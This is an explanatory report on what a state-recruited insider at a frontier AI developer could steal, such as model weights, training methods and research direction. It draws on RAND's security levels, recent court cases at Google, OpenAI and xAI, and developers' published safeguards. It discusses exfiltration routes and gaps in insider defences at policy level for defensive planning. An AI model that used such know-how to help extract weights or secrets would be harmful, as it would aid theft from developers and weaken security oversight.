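# What a state-recruited insider at a frontier AI developer could deliver

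## What is a state-recruited insider, and what does an AI developer hold that a state would want?

A state-recruited insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation who knowingly passes its secrets to a foreign government, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat. Governments have long recruited such people inside ministries and armies. Secrets of comparable interest are now held by frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government that wants those secrets can try to hack the company or recruit somebody who already works there. According to INSA (2021), a US trade association for intelligence and national security, a recruited employee can supply documents and data together with the context and know-how behind them. The value of that material depends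 on what the employee can reach or remember, and on what the sponsor (the government and the laboratories it supplies) can do with it.

### Four kinds of insider

Official definitions of an insider cover far more than spies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defining Insider Threats* includes anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. NPSA, Britain's protective security authority, has used nearly the same wording since May 2023. Both definitions include careless people as well as disloyal ones. Recruitment is the exception even among disloyal insiders. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) found that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 insiders, 14 per cent of the total. That count covers malicious insiders of every sort, so the share recruited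 by a state must be smaller.

Four kinds of insider within this broad group are easy to confuse. One is the employee recruited in place, who already has the job, the access and the trust of colleagues when the sponsor makes contact. The US research organisation RAND gives examples in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its study of how to protect AI models from theft. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen of the FBI said he spied for money. RAND also notes that a recruit may not know who the sponsor is. Someone who believes the material is going to a business or a good cause falls outside the strict definition above, but still knows that secrets are leaving the company, and the company's loss is the same.

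A placed employee is already working for the sponsor when they join the company. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of the Israel Institute for Biological Research, who passed information on weapons research to the Soviet Union. Placement costs more and takes longer than recruitment because the candidate has to get the job and then the access, but the sponsor secures the employee's loyalty before they are hired.

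Former employees can no longer access the developer's systems, but they remember what they learned there. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, points out that some of them may not realise that what they know is proprietary. Former employees' knowledge also starts to go out of date on the day they leave.

The last of these is the employee who leaks information without knowing it. An adversary can steer a friendly technical conversation, for instance at a conference dinner, until a researcher gives away something that matters, though what the adversary learns depends on what comes up. INSA would class this as an unintentional insider threat, because the employee does harm without meaning to.

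If the sponsor's engineers get stuck on a stolen method, they need someone who can look up the missing detail, and only a current employee who is knowingly cooperating can do that on request. Recruited and placed employees therefore matter most for an estimate of value, though a talkative former colleague may be nearly as valuable where the secret is an idea rather than a document.

### How a frontier model is made

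What a state would want to steal depends on how developers build a model. A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are called weights. During training, the model makes predictions about examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but still needs refining. In post-training, developers refine it, partly by training it on chosen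 examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, then release it and keep updating it.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The same assessment found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from making models larger. This shift matters to a thief because post-training methods are often cheap to apply once someone has worked them out, so more of the advantage lies in knowing the methods.

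### Weights, algorithmic insights and research direction

At the end of this process, a developer has a trained model, the know-how used to produce it, and knowledge of everything it tried along the way, any of which a state could want.

The weights are a very large file, running to terabytes for leading models, and are the product of the developer's spending on data, chips and research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense but still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network before training. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it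 from the structure of the weights.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by the stage at which they help:

- before and during pre-training, such as a new network design or a better way to clean data at scale;
- in post-training, such as a method for learning from human feedback;
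- when the finished model runs, such as a way to get the same answers from less hardware.

Insights include both the idea itself and its working implementation, but not the weights, the raw data or anything already public. Unlike the weights, an insight may exist in code, in a slide deck and in several people's heads at once, and some insights are short enough to pass on in conversation.

A state that obtains a model's weights can run that model immediately and adapt it to its own purposes without doing any research. An insight doesn't give the state a model, but the state can apply it to every model it builds from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. A state that had obtained the core technique before its inventors published it could have made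 all its later language models far more usable.

A training recipe is worth little to a recipient without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A recipient's ability to use what it is given is called absorptive capacity. A sponsor that lacks it might still sell the insight to someone better equipped, or use it to close one particular gap. Stolen weights demand less of the recipient, but they become less competitive as newer models appear. The two assets partly overlap, since access to the weights can reveal some of the innovations used to make them.

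Algorithmic progress is commonly measured in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite measurements on language models from 2012 to 2023, when the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.5) a year, which they round to three. The computing power spent on training frontier models was also growing about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew about fifteenfold a year. On these figures, a laboratory whose algorithms are one year out of date needs about three times as many chips to match a rival, and one two years behind needs about nine times as many.

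The factor of three describes the progress of the whole field, including published research that a sponsor can read without an insider. An insider's value lies only in the unpublished part, which the measurement does not separate out. The data also stop in 2023.

Research direction means what a developer is betting on, what it has tried, and what worked or failed. Neither RAND study treats this as a separate asset. The 2026 study comes closest, with an entry in its scheme for coding workshop notes that mentions the importance of knowing what does not work. Research direction seems worth listing separately because a developer's failures rarely appear in its code or products.

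The Chinese developer DeepSeek's spending hints at how much such knowledge could save. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Much of that hardware presumably served other purposes, so the difference between the two figures is not the amount spent on failed experiments. Still, the final run was clearly a small part of the effort, and a person who knows which experiments to skip could save a sponsor some of the rest.

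### RAND's levels of attacker and of security

How hard any of this is to steal depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 study defined five levels of attacker, called operational capacities, and the 2026 study uses them unchanged.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
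| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Each of the five security levels corresponds to one of the five attacker levels. For example, a company at security level 3 can likely thwart a level 3 attacker. The measures range from ordinary password rules to isolated buildings. RAND is more cautious about level 5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by level 5 attackers, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one. The 2026 study adds a separate scale for insights, so a company might protect its weights at level 4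 but its insights only at level 2.

RAND places insiders at level 3, alongside criminal gangs with ten professionals and a million dollars. An employee acting alone has far less money and skill than such a gang but much better access, and RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The grouping fits a disgruntled engineer but fits a state-recruited insider badly, because that person combines an employee's access with the staff, money and legal cover of an intelligence service at level 4 or 5. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 level 4 operations a year, so a government could support a source at an AI company without making the company its top priority.

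The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly reflects this. They discuss planted operatives under security level 4, where the main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups so that no one person can reach all of them. They concede that such operatives remain difficult to detect, and reserve government-style vetting for level 5. A company that has only reached level 3 has therefore prepared for other insiders, but not for planted operatives.

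These levels are based on expert judgement. For the July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 20 specialists rated how feasible various attacks were and how well defences would work. Ten of them met in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed remotely. The team also interviewed eight experts at length and searched the literature. The resulting catalogue lists 44 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at a secret. The team carried over 38 from the work on weights and added six for insights, including former employees and coaxing information out of unwitting staff.

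Three of the 20 specialists had a background in human intelligence and only one in AI research, so the group was better suited to judging how a spy might reach a secret than what the secret is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to quantify the harm from the theft of any particular insight, and they leave each company to decide which of its insights are sensitive.

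## What have employees taken from AI developers so far?

No court has found that a foreign government recruited the employee in any of the best-documented cases at AI developers. The closest cases involve a Google software engineer who stole files on AI hardware, an OpenAI engineer awaiting trial over a hidden recorder, and an xAI engineer whose former employer sued him. These cases still help estimate what a recruited insider could deliver, because they show what fairly ordinary employees reached, or allegedly tried to reach, and how far investigators got in tracing a link to a state.

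| | Google: Linwei Ding | OpenAI: Abdulrahman Alfozan | xAI: Xuechen Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Software engineer from 2019 | Engineer on a product team from July 2025 | Engineer who helped develop the Grok models |
| Taken or sought | More than 1,000 files on chips, networking and data-centre software | Allegedly, recordings of meetings and confidential documents | Allegedly, confidential files about Grok |
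| Recipient | His own start-up in China | Unclear | Allegedly, a competitor |
| Link to a state | Judge found the evidence insufficient | Prosecutors allege contact with a Saudi royal, but not that a state directed him | None alleged |
| Recipient's known gain | None | None | None |
| Legal position | Guilty on seven trade-secret counts; appealing | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in January 2027 | Civil suit filed in August 2025 |

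### Google and Linwei Ding

Prosecutors said Ding copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In a later indictment they raised the number to more than 1,000, and their evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages. Ding moved the material to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google. The Department of Justice announced his arrest in March 2024.

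The chips that train a large model must constantly exchange results, so a developer also needs a fast network between them and software to coordinate them. Ding's files described Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), the more common graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that joins the chips into a supercomputer. Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

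This material was valuable, but it concerned the infrastructure for training models rather than any particular model. Ding's case is therefore no evidence that an employee can steal model weights, and it has little bearing on the training methods a model researcher would know.

The intended recipients were companies. Ding began copying files when Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, was trying to recruit him as its chief technology officer.

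Ding founded his own company, Zhisuan, in 2023 while Google still employed him. That November he pitched it in Beijing at the demo day of MiraclePlus, an investment firm that runs a start-up camp (The Wire China, 2026).

Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Published accounts of the case describe plans and pitches but no working machine. Zhisuan's ability to use the technology was probably limited. Chip designs help only a company that can get chips made, and a start-up would struggle to do that. The designs for the software that coordinates the chips may have been more useful, since an engineer could adapt some of those ideas to whatever chips were available in China.

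In January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that the documents did not legally qualify as trade secrets and that prosecutors and Google were turning workplace rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

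On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions. An espionage conviction requires a jury to find that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria ruled that the evidence of this was insufficient. The trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in the words quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

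On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today puts it at $25,000. The restitution is a poor guide to what the files were worth, because courts use it to repay a victim's provable losses, and Google still had its technology after Ding copied it.

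Nobody proved that an intelligence service recruited Ding. The espionage counts required proof that he intended to benefit a government, not that he had been recruited, and the evidence did not establish even that intent. The strongest signs that he wanted to serve the state came after he had finished most of the copying. At the end of 2023, he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai municipal government and wrote that he planned to help China reach internationally competitive computing power, though an ambitious founder might write the same thing to win a grant.

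The US government has continued to act against Ding's network. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). That article still describes Ding as guilty of economic espionage, two months after Chhabria's ruling. The sanctions law covers foreign parties that take part in a significant theft of US trade secrets or benefit from one. All five targets are companies or funds, so the sanctions do not provide the missing evidence about the Chinese state. Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

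### OpenAI and the hidden recorder

The OpenAI case has more visible connections to a foreign government, but prosecutors have not proved their allegations at trial. They allege that Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September 2026 and concluded that it had been there for about two days. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or attend meetings there, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

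Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments, so a recorder there would have captured research direction. If the allegation is true, it also shows that an insider's usefulness can depend little on computer permissions. Alfozan's job got him into the building, though it did not entitle him to hear those conversations.

Prosecutors say they later found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many included discussion of what may be trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarised CNBC's reporting. If the recorder that OpenAI found was installed on about 28 September, it could not have made most of these recordings. Prosecutors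 also say he uploaded files to an outside storage service and photographed confidential documents, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

The allegations of Saudi contacts come mainly from a memo that prosecutors filed in October to keep him in jail. They wrote that he had frequently exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and repeatedly asked him to join it. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he agreed. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

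Prosecutors use "recruit" to mean that the royal tried to hire Alfozan. Governments and companies around the world try to hire AI engineers, and an offer of work at home does not by itself show that anyone told Alfozan to record an employer's meetings. The offer could be a reward or a cover for recording them, but prosecutors would need evidence of that connection.

They also pointed to his travel plans. Alfozan had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave, and federal agents arrested him three days before the flight. His wife and baby then left without him. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for the family's original tickets and a Saudi military official booked a replacement flight after the airline cancelled the first. The defence answered that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem and plans to return, and that the official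 is married to her sister. These answers appear in 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage.

Prosecutors have not alleged that a state directed the recording. Their only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In the October memo, they wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both, as quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). A private motive is plausible on the facts they allege, since he was also a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm.

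Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Later that month his lawyer argued for his release, saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had kept him in jail in October as a flight risk, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Tse said there was "no spy story" under discussion at that point, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

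By early December, prosecutors were asking a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026). His lawyer says he has complied with every condition of his release (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January.

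OpenAI said in October that it had no indications "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not mention documents or conversations, which prosecutors say he collected, so it and the allegations can both be true. A sponsor that received such recordings could learn a good deal without access to a model. Prosecutors have not publicly identified anyone who received them.

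### A civil suit at xAI and a proven recruit at Twitter

Of the three engineers, Xuechen Li worked most closely on the models. He helped train and develop Grok, the model family made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In a civil complaint filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that he copied confidential files in July, shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. The company said the files included technology better than ChatGPT's. In early September, a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

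xAI did not allege that any government was involved. The case matters here because of the access it implies. If xAI's account is right, an engineer who was about to leave could copy material that his employer considered central to its competitive position. But these are a plaintiff's claims, and a company suing over stolen secrets has every reason to describe them as precious.

One has to look outside AI to find a technology employee whom a state recruited. Ahmad Abouammo managed Middle East media partnerships at Twitter and took bribes to pass users' private information to Saudi officials and the royal family, who wanted to know about their critics. A jury found him guilty on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*.

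Abouammo's case includes evidence of a payment for information and of officials who received that information. The evidence against Ding and Alfozan has so far shown neither. Abouammo's case also shows that a useful source need not be a senior engineer. That lesson applies only partly to AI developers, because a government can use personal data about a dissident as soon as it arrives, whereas the value of a file on chip networking depends on how well the recipient can understand and apply it.

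### What the public record leaves out

All of these people became publicly known because an employer or investigator caught them, or believed they had caught them. A company that discovers a theft may also dismiss the employee quietly. The known cases probably overrepresent careless employees, and Ding's disorganised copying fits that pattern. A recruit helped by an intelligence service would presumably be harder to detect.

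The lack of a proven state recruit at an AI developer is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit had a one-in-ten chance of being publicly exposed by now. The chance that seven recruits would all remain unknown is then 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. For 20 recruits it is still about 12 per cent. On that assumption, hundreds of recruits would be hard to reconcile with the public record, but we can't tell from it whether there are none or a handful. A later section covers how likely exposure is and how long sources last before it.

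Court cases also overrepresent thefts that leave evidence a prosecutor can put before a jury, such as copied files and recordings. They may miss a researcher who explains a training method to a sponsor from memory, since that may leave no evidence. The cases provide the least evidence about frontier model researchers, whose knowledge a sponsor might want most. Ding worked on infrastructure and Alfozan on products. Only Li's case comes close to frontier model research, and no court has tested xAI's claims about him at trial.

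The cases also take a long time to surface. Ding began copying in 2022 and the jury reached its verdict in 2026, so his case reflects Google's defences from several years ago. Developers may have tightened their controls since then, but they also have more worth stealing.

Even a complete list of thefts would not show what the recipients gained. Prosecutors can prove trade-secret theft without showing that anyone used the secret, and the charge against Alfozan concerns the act of recording, whatever the recorder picked up. Prosecutors may also have intelligence about a foreign government that they do not want to disclose in open court. That possibility is not evidence against either man, but it means the charges may not include everything investigators know.

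## Which employees can reach the model weights, and could one of them take them?

An employee can use a model's weights every day without being able to copy them. Starting a training run or typing a question into the finished model makes a computer read the weights, but the employee doesn't need their own copy. RAND concluded in 2024 that most uses do not require the freedom to read the full weights, so a developer can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. Probably only a small minority of the employees who work with the weights could therefore take them, though no developer appears to publish the number.

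### What each role needs to reach

Much of the technical staff at a frontier developer works on pre-training, post-training or inference (running the finished model for users). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees out of reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference and into alignment (making models behave as intended). The company can withdraw their old permissions when they move, but they will still have the knowledge they gained in their previous roles.

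Some people with inside access are not employees. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Outside scrutiny makes a company's safety claims easier to check, but it also gives the company more people to vet.

The table separates what sources document about each role from what the work seems to require. Access varies by developer, so the last column describes a typical case.

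| Role | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training researchers | Need to know the architecture (RAND) | Start training runs that read and write the weights; know the training recipe |
| Post-training researchers | Nothing specific | Train further from a base model; know the feedback and reward methods |
| Inference engineers | Need to know the architecture (RAND) | Maintain the software that loads the weights; some can probably reach the file |
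| Infrastructure engineers | Ding, at Google, reached files on chips, networking and data-centre software | Administer the machines and storage that hold the weights |
| Security administrators | Nothing specific | Grant, review and log other people's access; need no copy themselves |
| Product staff | Alfozan's job at OpenAI did not entitle him to attend executive meetings | Put questions to finished models; know release plans |
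| Executives | Discuss unpublished research and plans, according to prosecutors in the OpenAI case | Know research direction across teams; have no need for the weights |
| Outside evaluators | Have employee-like access to models at Anthropic (Johnson) | Test unreleased models; rarely need the file |

If these inferences are right, seniority is a poor guide to who could take the weights. A well-known researcher may know the company's best methods but have no way to copy a model, while a little-known storage engineer may be able to copy one without knowing those methods. A company that monitors only its best-known staff would therefore protect its methods better than its weights.

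### The five settings in which a developer must protect weights

Access to the weights also depends on how and where the model is being trained or used. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the five settings that RAND's 2024 study analysed: training, research, internal use, service to the public and deployment on customers' premises.

During training, the weights are held in the memory of thousands of chips and change constantly. The training software saves copies at intervals so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work, and the developer has to protect every copy. Infrastructure engineers need control of the training machines to keep the run going.

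Access to the weights is probably hardest to restrict in research. People who study how a model works may need to inspect or alter its weights directly, which they can't do through an interface that passes only questions and answers. A developer can give them smaller models for much of this work, or let them run experiments on machines that never release the weights.

An employee who uses the model to write code or summarise documents needs only its answers, so internal use is easier to control. The company can also decide how many employees may use a model. According to Johnson, Anthropic recently limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

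Members of the public also receive only the model's answers. But to serve them, the developer must keep copies of the weights on many online machines. RAND noted that having to keep a commercial model constantly available limits how far a company can isolate it.

When a model runs on a customer's premises, the developer depends on the customer's staff and security as well as its own. RAND counted at least one known leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. It cited news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and a copy soon appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. Both copies seem to have leaked through an outside recipient, so neither case is evidence that a developer's own employee can defeat its protections.

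### Why the size of the file matters

Frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND expected them to keep growing. Their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Suppose a developer limits all traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights to ten million bits a second. A one-terabyte file (eight trillion bits) would take more than nine days to leave, even if nothing else used the connection. A 1,000-word description of a training method, at about 6,000 bytes, would take less than a hundredth of a second.

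The limit in this example is invented, but any such limit gives defenders far longer to notice someone taking weights than someone taking an idea. A limit helps only if somebody measures the traffic and acts on an alarm, and only while the weights stay on machines the company controls. RAND's weight benchmark therefore requires developers to keep weights on servers, not laptops, from level 2 upwards.

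Insights are much harder to confine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as ideas someone might share in a 30-minute call. Participants in their workshop said even some of the most transformative insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. One example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

Some insights are also bulky. A custom training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to pass on from memory. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer cannot count on its best ideas being hard to take.

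### The protections that developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published something about how they protect weights, but the level of detail varies widely. OpenAI gave one of the more concrete accounts in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Employees need approval from more than one person to reach the storage that holds research weights, and the research environment can send data only to internet destinations OpenAI has approved in advance. Anthropic announced comparable controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the environment that holds them.

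A two-person rule, which requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, should prevent a single recruit from taking them. The second person has to understand the request and feel free to refuse it. Administrators of the approval system could weaken the rule for everyone, so a company that applies it to researchers but not to administrators leaves out some of the people best placed to get round it.

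Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have committed more to outcomes than to particular controls. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends level 2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. RAND's levels take insiders into account only from level 3, so Google DeepMind could judge a model dangerous and still not recommend security meant to protect against insiders.

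Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) limits access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts, but does not give the size of either group. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI aims to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its Grok models, a standard that does not cover theft by governments.

These documents date from 2024 and 2025, and companies often revise such commitments. The documents focus on weights and contain little detail about how each company divides research secrets among its staff.

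### Which insiders Anthropic's protections were meant to stop

Of the five companies, Anthropic has been the most explicit about insiders. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties security to what its models can do, and Anthropic applied a stricter standard, called ASL-3, to models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. In the May 2025 version of the policy, that standard is meant to protect against theft by ordinary employees, criminal gangs and corporate spies. It excludes insiders whom a state has compromised and "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as employees who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

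In 2025, Anthropic did not claim that this standard would stop a state-recruited insider, or any disloyal employee who could reach the weights. It also excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, because it judged that models of that class should not meaningfully increase the harm such attackers could do. That reasoning concerns the danger to the public, but a government might want the weights for their commercial or military value even if they added nothing to its weapons programmes.

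Employees whom the standard excludes would still have to get past the two-person rule and the limit on outgoing data, but Anthropic did not promise that these controls would stop them.

Anthropic has changed the policy since then, so the 2025 wording may be out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the latest revisions, which concern capability thresholds, reporting dates, redactions and governance. None appears to extend the protections to more kinds of insider. The report also lists weight security, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes among the measures for blocking harmful actions by Anthropic's own AI models.

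### Anthropic's decision to delay training

By late 2026, Anthropic had decided that its security was not good enough for its next model. It delayed pre-training of that model by at least six weeks, from November to January, primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November essay by the company's chief executive, describes the delay among steps Anthropic took voluntarily and proposes laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) contains the relevant passage.

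Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that accepts such a delay evidently takes the theft of weights seriously. It is less clear how much of that concern is about insiders.

The security work described in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) seems aimed mainly at outsiders. Anthropic is replacing third-party components in its software with its own code, which removes some ways a hacker might get in but does little about an employee who already has access. Amodei also suggested that auditors use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their weights. Those tests would cover insider threats only if the auditors started with an employee's access.

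### What stronger protection against insiders would involve

RAND's scheme gives a fuller picture of what defending against a recruit would take, because the measures in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 study are designed for insiders, and a developer has to add them to an appropriate level of protection for its weights. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also does everything required at level 3.

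At level 3, a company starts to plan for theft by its own staff. It screens new hires, carries out spot checks and uses software that learns how people normally use its systems and flags unusual activity. It bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research and controls screen capture. Employees receive powerful permissions only when a task requires them. The company also sorts its secrets into formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people and its own non-disclosure agreement, and monitors what passes between compartments.

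Level 4 requires at least two people for access to the most sensitive insights. Encryption and operating system controls separate the compartments, so even an administrator in one cannot read files in another. Written rules alone could not stop someone who controls the machine. The company also plants misinformation to help trace leaks.

Under Level 4, employees must also report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They must also take holidays and rotate duties, partly because a colleague who covers for someone may notice irregularities that person could otherwise hide.

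At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments. Staff who handle certain insights need a government clearance or an equivalent check, and they cannot do that work remotely. The benchmark includes on-site living quarters. Its restrictions allow no exceptions, even when a system fails and the person who could repair it isn't allowed access to it. The buildings alone can take years to plan, build and accredit, so a company cannot adopt level 5 in response to a sudden warning.

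### What compartmentalisation costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the burden to become noticeable at level 3, but they compare it with what security-conscious defence contractors already maintain. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a developer works, because AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. A result in data cleaning, for instance, may make sense only to someone who also knows the network's design and the training method. If each of these belongs to a separate top compartment, then under level 5, nobody is allowed to know all three. Teams might also repeat one another's failed experiments because nobody was allowed to tell them about the failures.

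The same boundaries mean that one recruit gives a sponsor only one part of the recipe. To get the rest, the sponsor needs more recruits, and the exposure of any of them may alert the company to the others. Compartmentalisation protects research direction less well than methods, because it does less to limit the people who coordinate the work. An executive who divides computing power among five projects has to know roughly what each one is for, even without knowing how any of them works.

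The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations are primary risks to insights. They also agreed that compartments are essential, and they largely agreed on the basic measures at levels 1 and 2.

Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that acoustically isolated rooms and shielding against electronic emissions were necessary or worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may be generalising from the attackers it knows, since security engineers at companies mostly see attacks through software and intelligence officers have seen governments plant microphones.

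The other dispute was about whether strong security is worth the lost productivity for a particular company, which depends on how valuable the company's insights are and how likely a state is to try to steal them. Experts on both sides generally did not deny that strong security was needed or that it would hurt productivity.

Whether strict compartments are worthwhile depends heavily on how much they slow research and how likely they are to prevent a theft. For a rough calculation, suppose they slow a developer's research by 10 per cent, which loses it about 1.2 months of progress every year whether or not anyone attempts a theft. Suppose also that they prevent a theft that would otherwise have a 20 per cent chance of happening each year. The compartments are then worthwhile only if the average theft would reduce the company's lead by more than six months (1.2 divided by 0.2). If the chance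 of theft is 5 per cent, the threshold is two years.

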